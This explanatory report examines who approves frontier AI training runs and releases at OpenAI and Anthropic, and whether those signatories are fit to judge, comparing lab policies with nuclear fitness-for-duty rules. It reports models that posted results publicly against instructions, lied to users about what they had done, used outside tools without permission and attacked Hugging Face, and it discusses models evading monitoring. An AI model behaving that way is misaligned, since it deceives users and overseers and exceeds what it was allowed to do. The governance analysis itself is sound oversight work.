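# Human sign-off and fitness of staff for safety-critical release decisions at AI labs

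## What an AI lab signs off, and what it means to be fit to sign

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. For each one, someone has to approve the start of the training computation, accept the test results as good enough, and allow first staff and then the public to use the model. A sign-off is the recorded approval that each of these steps needs before it can go ahead. An approval counts as a sign-off only if the person or body giving it has the authority to refuse.

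AI developers publish safety frameworks, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions, including when to refuse approval. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. These conditions concern the model and its safeguards, not whether the people who approve the model are in a fit state to judge it. Other industries have regulated the fitness of staff in safety-critical roles for decades.

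### Four decisions on the way to release

Suppose a lab plans a model larger than its last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides such a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. The lab makes two decisions during research, whether to train the model and whether to accept its test results. It then decides whether to deploy the model internally and whether to deploy it externally, which makes four decisions in all.

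The training run is the computation that produces the model or trains it further. In the stage called reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results. Managers decide whether to start a run before the finished model exists, so they have to rely on indirect evidence about how earlier or smaller models behaved and whether the monitoring and the sandbox (the sealed-off computing environment in which the model works) hold up under attack. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given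 context. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now. OpenAI's guidelines also cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Staff may also have to decide, at any hour, whether to continue a run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

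Staff can reverse most of a training run by stopping it, returning to an earlier saved copy or deleting the model, but they cannot recall anything that has already got out. A model can leak or be stolen before release, which is why the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommended risk assessments before development as well as before deployment. Wrongly approving a run may therefore do no harm if the containment works, but a great deal if it fails. Wrongly refusing one wastes time and computing capacity, and may put the lab behind its competitors. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. It said its new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI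 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI later said that a suspension of training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, and that it had made the choice without knowing whether other labs held to comparable standards.

Once there is a model to test, the lab runs evaluations, which measure what it can do, how it behaves or whether its safeguards hold. The decider receives scores and written findings and has to judge whether they support the conclusion the lab wants to draw. People who later approve internal use or release will rely on an accepted result and have little reason to reopen it, even though this looks like the easiest of the four decisions to reverse because staff can always run a test again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how relying on earlier results can go wrong. After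 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

A test can also do harm while it runs. In one internal evaluation, the same model posted its result on a public website despite instructions to post only on an internal channel. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but outsiders had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Wrongly refusing to sign off test results usually does less harm. Staff repeat the work, and the schedule slips.

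The next decision is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. The evidence now includes the evaluation results and a plan for monitoring the model in use. A lab can withdraw access quickly, as OpenAI did with its long-running model before restoring limited access under new safeguards. It is harder to trace and reverse everything the model did in the meantime, particularly if staff had used it on the code or research for its successor. One of the two dangers that Stix and colleagues examine is of this kind, with a model covertly pursuing its own goals while it automates the lab's research. But wrongly refusing internal deployment loses productivity and can also leave failures undiscovered. At OpenAI, limited internal use exposed failures that the lab's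 tests had missed.

Outsiders see very little of a lab's decision to deploy a model internally, and the lab's signatories are close to the only check on it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with drug development, where companies must send trial protocols and results to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Most duties on AI developers begin only with external release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) examines whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment at all, which is unsettled. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. By November OpenAI was also requiring a safety review before internal use, but OpenAI conducts that review itself.

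The decision to release a model publicly has the most evidence behind it, because the lab has by then watched the model at work. It is also the hardest to reverse. The lab can switch off a model that customers reach through its servers, but it cannot undo what they have done with it. If the lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy permanently. A mistaken approval can give a very large number of people access to a dangerous capability. If the lab wrongly withholds the model, customers go without a useful product and the lab loses income, while a competitor may release something no safer. OpenAI accepted this kind of loss when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety standards.

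At all four points, refusing to sign off hurts the lab immediately, while the harm from a mistaken approval is uncertain, may come months later and falls partly on people outside the lab. Approving is therefore probably easier for someone who is too tired to argue.

### Who prepares, advises, decides, vetoes and oversees

Each sign-off involves several people with different jobs. Researchers and engineers prepare the evidence. Advisers read it and make a recommendation, and a decider then approves or rejects the step. Someone else may hold a veto, which can stop the step even if the decider approves it. Overseers, often on the board, check that everyone else has done their job properly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes three of these roles. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and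 a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

Advice and a veto differ in effect only when people disagree. The decider can go ahead despite an adviser's objection, which stays on the record, but a veto-holder's objection stops the step. The difference also matters for fitness. The decider still has a chance to catch a flaw that an exhausted adviser overlooks. But if an exhausted veto-holder overlooks the flaw, the veto goes unused, and outsiders can't distinguish that from considered approval.

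卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines give each senior leader who reviews the safety case for an RL run a separate veto. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three reviewers misses a serious flaw 20 per cent of the time and wrongly objects to a sound plan 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If each holds a veto, a flawed plan passes only when all three miss the flaw, which happens in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but at least one of them blocks a sound plan 27 per cent of the time. If they decide by majority vote instead, they pass about 10 per cent of flawed plans and block fewer than 3 per cent of sound ones.

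If all three reviewers have the same bad week and each misses a flaw half the time, the share of flawed plans that pass under the veto rule rises from 0.8 to 12.5 per cent, even though the procedure has not changed. The shared deadline is what safety engineers call a common cause, a condition that weakens several safeguards at once. If the bad week also makes the reviewers overlook the same flaws, the share is even higher.

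When a committee approves a release, its members can make up for a colleague who is unwell, provided that they notice and that enough of them are fit. But fitness can only be assessed in individuals, and each member can assume that another read the appendix. A named person is a single point of failure, but others can question, test or replace them. The US rule on fitness for duty at nuclear plants, reproduced in the eCFR's *Fitness for Duty Programs*, has a definition that helps identify this person. Someone is "directing" work if they take part in it and either make technical decisions "without subsequent technical review" or are ultimately responsible for getting it right. At a lab, that description fits whoever gives the final approval, after which nobody reviews the decision.

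### Unfit, or wrong for another reason

Fitness for duty means being physically and mentally able to do a given job safely at a given time. Someone with a fever may be fit to answer email but unfit to weigh a safety case. Impairment is the temporary or permanent loss of that ability through sleep loss, alcohol, other drugs, illness or acute distress. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, takes a similarly broad view. Its *Fitness-for-Duty Programs* refers to substances "legal or illegal" and to impairment "from any cause", which includes the effects of prescribed sedatives as well as cocaine, and can include those of grief.

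The nuclear rule defines fatigue separately, as a decline in cognitive and motor functioning caused by inadequate rest. Under the rule, fatigue is acute when its causes lie within the past 24 hours, and cumulative when it builds up over consecutive days without enough rest. A manager who has sat through one all-night meeting may look as tired as one in the fifth week of a product push, but a free evening will help the first manager much more.

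Occupational physicians sometimes define fitness more broadly. *Fitness for Duty*, a guide from the American College of Occupational and Environmental Medicine, considers an employee unfit if they cannot do the job properly, safely and competently, "regardless of the reason". Taken literally, that would include a healthy person who never learned the job, but the guide's recommendations are narrower. It recommends neuropsychological testing when neither lack of training nor poor supervision explains bad performance, and it warns employers against using such tests for behavioural problems that management should handle.

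The narrower sense of fitness is useful here because the remedies differ. An unfit decider needs to stop, recover and come back after a check. For impairment that suggests neither substance abuse nor fatigue, the NRC rule lets a worker return only once the condition has resolved and the worker has been formally determined fit. An incompetent decider would make the same mistake when well rested, and needs training or a different job. A decider under commercial pressure may see the danger and approve anyway because delay is expensive. Rest will not help with that, but a later deadline might, or a veto for someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch. A decider with a conflict of interest, such as shares that will rise sharply in value on release, should hand the decision to somebody else.

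In practice, tiredness and pressure overlap. One deadline can both cut a manager's sleep and make it harder to refuse, and afterwards nobody can say with confidence which led them to sign. The distinction still matters, because a lab that blames every bad approval on tiredness will send people home to rest when it should move the deadline.

### Test the person, ask the person, ask the colleagues

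An organisation has three ways to learn that a decider is unfit, and the nuclear rule uses all of them.

Testing looks the most objective, but a test detects only the substances it targets. The eCFR text requires plants to test for marijuana, cocaine, a group of opioids, amphetamines, phencyclidine and alcohol. Plants may add other drugs, but the required list omits ketamine, LSD and the common sedatives. A urine test also can't show that someone slept for three hours or had a frightening diagnosis that morning. For marijuana and cocaine, the laboratory looks for a metabolite, a substance the body makes from the drug, which proves past use but is little evidence of present ability. A full medical evaluation covers more, but it often takes more than one session, and ACOEM concedes that the result is sometimes "unrevealing".

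Asking people whether they are fit to work takes little effort and can cover any cause of unfitness. A self-report is a person's own statement to the organisation that they are unfit, have made an error or have broken a rule. When a nuclear plant calls someone in for an unscheduled shift, it must have them state whether they feel fit and whether they have drunk alcohol within the abstinence period set by the plant's policy, which must be at least five hours. The rule forbids penalising them for drinking during that period before an unscheduled call. If someone says they are too tired to work safely, the plant must either carry out a formal fatigue assessment or give them at least ten hours' rest before they return, as the eCFR sets out.

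Self-report can be unreliable because people must judge their condition with the same faculties that it may have dulled, a problem researchers have studied in experiments on sleep loss. People may also be afraid to answer honestly because they could lose a promotion or their part in decisions. A promise of no penalty helps with that fear, but it doesn't help people recognize an impairment when they sincerely feel fine.

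Peer observation, known in nuclear rules as behavioural observation, means noticing and reporting signs of unfitness or error in a colleague. It can catch signs that the person misses. Nuclear plants must train their workers to recognise declining performance and changes in behaviour, and workers must report any concern about another person's fitness. Under the rules, supervisors, relatives and co-workers in the same group may not assess that person's fitness, because personal ties could sway them.

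That bar protects the assessment but not the report. Colleagues stay silent out of loyalty or doubt, or because the person they would report decides their pay. The last reason is likely to matter a lot at an AI lab, where the people who sign are senior to most of those who could observe them. Colleagues who have worked the same hours towards the same launch may also be too tired to notice anything, which is another instance of the common-cause problem.

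The nuclear rule prescribes these three methods but gives no figures for how many unfit people each one catches. Evidence on that has to come from organisations that relied on the methods or did without them, at AI labs, before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, in nuclear power stations, in airline cockpits and in hospitals. For each case, we need to know which methods people used, whether they covered those who made the decisions or only those who carried them out, and what happened as a result.

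## OpenAI: who can approve or stop a training run or a release

One person at OpenAI has the final say on a release. The company's Preparedness Framework reserves final decisions for "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter arrangement for training runs, in which any one of several senior leaders could block a run.

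### How a release reaches the chief executive

Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, covers models that help people make biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger. A model with "High" capability significantly worsens an existing route to severe harm, and a model with "Critical" capability opens a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

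Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release must go through the process. An agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that only staff will use must also go through it if the agent substantially advances what such systems can do. If it is unclear whether a model qualifies, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Staff begin with automated tests, with warning levels set in advance. They compile the scores in a Capabilities Report for the group, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. The group weighs the scores against the other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which is slower work such as having human experts attack the model or commissioning outside tests.

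A model over a threshold also needs a Safeguards Report. In it, staff set out the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which favours small fixes over long delays.

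The chief executive or the designated person then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. Under Appendix B, they need neither the Safety Advisory Group's agreement nor its participation, and the group has no ability to "filibuster". The group's recommendation is therefore not a sign-off, and a launch could go ahead even if every member were ill that week.

The person in leadership whom the group advises also appoints its members for one-year terms, may reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. The chair in April 2025 was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the publication that one-year terms balance continuity with fresh perspectives. The short terms also make it easy for leadership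 to drop a member who objects too often, although there is no evidence that it has done so.

Appendix B does not address the fitness of the people making decisions. It sets no quorum and no minimum time for reading the reports, and it has no procedure for replacing a member who is ill or exhausted. The chief executive may delegate a decision but is never required to.

The chief executive may also know some of the evidence only second-hand. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved (*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next). Such delegation is normal in a large company, but it means that checking only the final decider's fitness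 would miss the people whose judgement he relies on.

### What the board can reverse

Under Appendix B, the board's Safety and Security Committee can review these decisions and require reports from leadership, but the board holds the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs the committee. In 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure (Fortune, 2025). The committee's role therefore now rests on those agreements as well as on a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

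Appendix B does not require the board to approve a release beforehand. The directors' power to reverse a decision is most useful before a launch, or during a training run that staff can still stop, so they need to hear about a disagreement in time. Committee members can ask for reports, but Appendix B does not require the chief executive to tell them when overruling the Safety Advisory Group.

If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because staff learn something new about a model's safety, OpenAI can ask the group to fast-track the report. The chair should meanwhile coordinate an immediate response with leadership, so two people may have to decide what to do first. The fast track is for sudden danger, so a hurried product launch would still go through the ordinary process, which has no minimum length.

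Employees may also request a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework. These provisions concern the model and the rules, so an employee who thinks a member of the group is too exhausted to judge a report would have to present this as a breach, but no rule in Appendix B makes it one.

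OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework adds legal responsibility. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The newer framework's threshold for harm is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the European Union and is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice, and its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI refers readers back to Appendix B for who decides about deployment. Regulators therefore know which company is accountable for a bad release, but the framework does not name an individual who is accountable for approving it.

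OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. After an accident, this record could help an investigator establish what the decision-makers believed, but it would not show how long they had been awake unless someone had recorded that.

### Stopping a training run

The Preparedness Framework mainly covers deployment. Its most direct restriction on training applies when a model reaches Critical capability. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

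That situation arose before the update. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI kept a significant number of Astra jobs paused until it could move them to more secure systems. Other Astra training and evaluation continued because it already met the new requirements. Whether this counts as halting development depends on whether those requirements amount to the Critical standard that version 2 had left unwritten. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was still preparing another version that month. In the meantime, the people deciding which jobs could run had to interpret a rule whose main term was undefined.

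The 28 September guidelines for reinforcement learning runs are mostly worded as proposals. OpenAI wrote that safety documentation "should be required" and that it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

According to 卜, the senior leaders with a veto would include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The senior managers in charge of the run would be accountable for the safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI would make both part of their performance reviews. This is meant to encourage training teams to pursue safety and alignment on their own initiative.

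The blogger thezvi noted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines also have a heading for dissents, in the form of "pre-mortems". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. This could help tired reviewers because it makes objecting part of the task, so nobody has to find the energy to interrupt a meeting that is going well.

Parts of this are now in force. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification, and that frontier training resumed on 1 October after a pause. By November OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. The vetoes and performance reviews are less settled. 卜's report said the recommendations were already being put into practice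 but were likely to change. None of these accounts names the person who approves the justification for a given job, or describes a leader using a veto.

A head of research on the list of reviewers could be reviewing a run they are also responsible for. Linking incidents to their performance review gives them a reason to look for flaws beforehand, but also a reason to understate an incident afterwards. This could weaken any safeguard that depends on people reporting their own errors.

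A veto can also make a post less independent, because a company may fill a post that can stop a run with someone more accommodating than it would have chosen for a purely advisory one. An independent adviser who spots a problem and has to persuade others can be more useful than a veto-holder who spots nothing. thezvi would instead spread vetoes more widely, to the board and to technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. The veto-holders would then have different bosses and perhaps different deadlines.

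Altman and Brockman have since proposed industry-wide standards. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set capability threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom noted that the proposals don't specify who would enforce the limits.

### Three vetoes and one shared deadline

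The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how much protection three vetoes give if the people who hold them get tired. Three reviewers can each veto a training run whose safety case contains a serious flaw, so the flaw passes only if all three miss it. A rested reviewer misses it 10 per cent of the time and a tired one 40 per cent. Reviewers are tired in 30 per cent of decisions. Apart from the effect of tiredness, one reviewer missing the flaw does not change the chance that another misses it.

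Suppose first that the reviewers get tired for unrelated reasons, such as a new baby or a cold, so their bad days coincide only by chance. Each reviewer then misses the flaw 19 per cent of the time on average (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4), and all three miss it in about 0.7 per cent of decisions (0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19).

Now suppose that all three are working towards the same launch and are always tired at the same time. In the 70 per cent of decisions when they are rested, the flaw passes 0.1 per cent of the time. In the 30 per cent when they are tired, it passes 6.4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Overall, the flaw passes in about 2.0 per cent of decisions (0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.064), nearly three times as often as before.

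Each reviewer is as reliable in the second case as in the first, so an auditor who checked them one at a time would find the same 19 per cent in both. The extra risk comes entirely from all the reviewers being tired at once, which is when about 96 per cent of the flaws that get through do so.

Adding a fourth reviewer who works to the same deadline and gets tired with the others would reduce the share of flaws that pass from 2.0 to about 0.8 per cent. Keeping three reviewers but making sure that one is always rested would reduce it to about 0.55 per cent. Postponing every decision until all three have recovered would reduce it to 0.1 per cent, but would delay 30 per cent of decisions. If the head of research never objects to their own run, only two vetoes count, and the share rises to 5.5 per cent, assuming the remaining two reviewers tire together.

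Real reviewers would probably do worse than these figures, because their misses are not independent even when they are rested. They read the same safety case, written by the same team, and an omission in it would mislead all of them.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's leaders are busiest at the same time. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said in July 2026 that it was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly", as quoted by Gizmodo. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches before he quit, described a culture of "perpetual sprints". He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. Robinson left as a critic, and neither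 he nor Chen gave figures for hours or sleep. But if he is right about the sprints, extra layers staffed by the same people would provide less protection than he wants.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 use different evidence at each stage. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains wider access, more depends on its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as people intend. Someone reviewing a training run therefore mainly judges whether the containment will hold, while someone reviewing a release also has to judge the model's behaviour, which is harder to test.

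It is less clear who carries out these reviews. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The Preparedness Framework has the group assess every deployment it covers, but under the "may" wording, some of the newer stage reviews could finish without the group. Outsiders have begun to see some of the evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of what Altman had promised.

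GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public example of OpenAI refusing a release. In September 2026, Maxwell Zeff of the Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had scrapped the model over concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two respects. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

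Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe by showing, for example, that it gives very little sign of deception or that it consistently follows instructions. The test results undermined both arguments. They were also comparative, which made them easier to review than the question of whether a new kind of risk is acceptable, because a tired person can still see that a score is worse than last month's.

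None of the accounts identifies who made the decision. Jain gave the reasons, and Zeff attributed the decision to the company. Under Appendix B, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Altman described the decision to CNBC as part of the "normal course" of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

Staff noticed a problem, reported it and got the release stopped, which is how the process should work. But this was a mild test, because safety and commercial reasons mostly favored the same decision. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, the new version was worse in ways customers would notice, and OpenAI could keep the underlying model for further training. OpenAI did give something up, since thezvi thought the decision left its rival Anthropic with a clear lead. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and only the safety staff objected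 to, when everyone involved was short of sleep.

### Who is left to prepare the evidence

All of these decisions depend on the people who write the reports. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The team had assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models and designed ways to contain them. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web's summary of the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risk, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

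OpenAI denied the Financial Times report the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that senior specialists in different areas now lead the work, but they disagree about whether those specialists still make up a team. The arrangement was partly in place by April 2025, when a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work. On the available evidence, "disbanded" may be too strong. But OpenAI did not mention a head of preparedness in its reply, although it had listed that post separately from the head of safety systems in its Frontier Governance Framework in May.

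Constantin concluded that "no single team now holds the whole picture". This would matter because some of the worst risks span more than one category. The Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that combines strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. Such a model might get past OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk as well. A cyber specialist and a specialist in autonomous behaviour could each judge the risk in their own area tolerable. If no team assesses the two risks together, the task falls to Jain or the Safety Advisory Group.

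The leaders of this work have changed often. Aleksander Mądry, who had led the preparedness team, moved to other work in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring. Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety teams, left in July 2026. Jain replaced him as interim head of safety systems under Mia Glaese, a vice-president and the head of alignment, according to Gizmodo. A new leader may be fit for duty and still not know which test gave a misleading result a year earlier.

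By August OpenAI was calling Jain its "head of safety", which is also the title of one of the proposed veto-holders. If the titles refer to the same post, its holder manages the specialists who assess the risks and then reviews the safety case for a run. If that person were exhausted, they could miss the same flaw at both stages.

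## Anthropic and Google DeepMind: named officers, councils and outside checks

OpenAI leaves the final decision on a release to one person. Anthropic divides such decisions between two people, and Google DeepMind gives them to committees. In October 2026, an outside evaluator began working inside Anthropic, with wide access to information but no power to stop a training run or a release.

### Two people have to approve at Anthropic

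Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on the Risk Report, in which the company describes the dangers of its models, the safeguards against them and its reasons for proceeding. Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Other staff then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, receive the report and comments. These two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it.

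The officer's other duties include approving individual development and deployment decisions, interpreting the policy where its meaning is unclear, checking major contracts against it, making sure the work has enough resources, and receiving reports of violations. Staff can report violations to another executive instead, and a complaint about the officer must reach a board member. Even so, one exhausted officer could misread a rule, approve a model based on that misreading, and then dismiss the first complaint about it.

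The policy does not name the officer or state who appoints them. It has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, or for finding a substitute if either is ill. Since both must approve a plan, either should be able to stop it by refusing. But if the chief executive can replace the officer, the officer's refusal is a weaker check than the policy suggests.

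After approving a report, the two executives send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors. They must include their decisions and the internal criticism. OpenAI's framework does not require this of its chief executive. Anthropic's directors and trustees should therefore learn of any serious staff objection, though normally only after the decision.

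The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if a marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for an argument based on what its competitors are doing. For example, Anthropic might conclude that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but argue that a rival's product already offers the same help. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major. It will probably be the executives who would otherwise decide alone.

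Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so most releases happen between reports. If it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as sabotage by the model itself. Staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still appear reasonable. That review could expose a bad approval but comes too late to prevent it, so until then the safeguard is the officer's own approval.

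### Fewer fixed rules since version 3

The officer's post is older than the current policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, treated an assessment result as satisfactory only if the model was far enough below the danger thresholds for existing safeguards to be enough, or if it had crossed a threshold and the stronger safeguards were already in place. If Anthropic needed stronger safeguards and could not implement them immediately, it had to act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

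Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, dropped the promise to reach an acceptable level of risk whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a list discussed in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin counts the change among the company's failings because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Anthropic will still delay a very capable model if the company is clearly ahead of everyone else and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have better protections. Version 3.1 added a reminder that the company can pause whenever it sees fit.

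Version 3 depends more than version 2.2 on the state of mind of the two people who sign, because a fixed rule is easier to apply when tired. An officer who could point to a missing safeguard under version 2.2 has to judge under version 3 whether a model's benefits justify its risks, perhaps with rivals' plans as part of the argument, and may have to defend that judgement against a chief executive who disagrees.

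Fixed deadlines can cause hurried work, as Anthropic found in 2024. In its public record of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company found that the three-month interval pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods, so it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This gave the people who run the tests more time, but nobody has published a similar allowance for the people who approve the results.

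Later revisions moved some oversight from the staff to the Trust. In April 2026 the trustees gained the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July the company stopped sending unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, citing secrecy and its own growth. At least 200 employees must still receive them, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. That still leaves many colleagues who might notice a mistake, but they can only raise concerns.

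An external review is required only if the trustees ask for one or if two conditions are both met: the public version of the report must omit information important to judging the risk, and the report must cover a "highly capable" model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the second condition a very high bar. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically and AI itself probably caused the acceleration. The reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. A serious criticism could therefore arrive 37 days after the board saw the report, and longer after the two executives approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish external reviews before the board finishes its own.

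The policy bars these reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation's chain of command, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. It sets no comparable condition for the officer or the chief executive, even though Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. An independent firm also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. The firm could confirm that both executives had approved a report, but it does not assess whether their decision was a good one.

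One of Anthropic's longer-term plans comes closer to monitoring the people who make decisions. For models that could automate AI research, it intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders", human or otherwise. Its recommendations for the industry would restrict even a chief executive's ability to bypass the rules. The aim is to catch sabotage and misuse. Such a system could in principle also detect that a manager had approved a safety document at four in the morning, but Anthropic has not proposed using it that way.

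In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, for its next model from that month to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and do more work on alignment, and it will wait longer if the improvements are still inadequate in January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as writing that no security incident had prompted the delay. The decision shows that the company can hold back a run without an emergency or a rule that forces it to. Both reports present the delay as the company's decision, so it is unclear what part the officer played.

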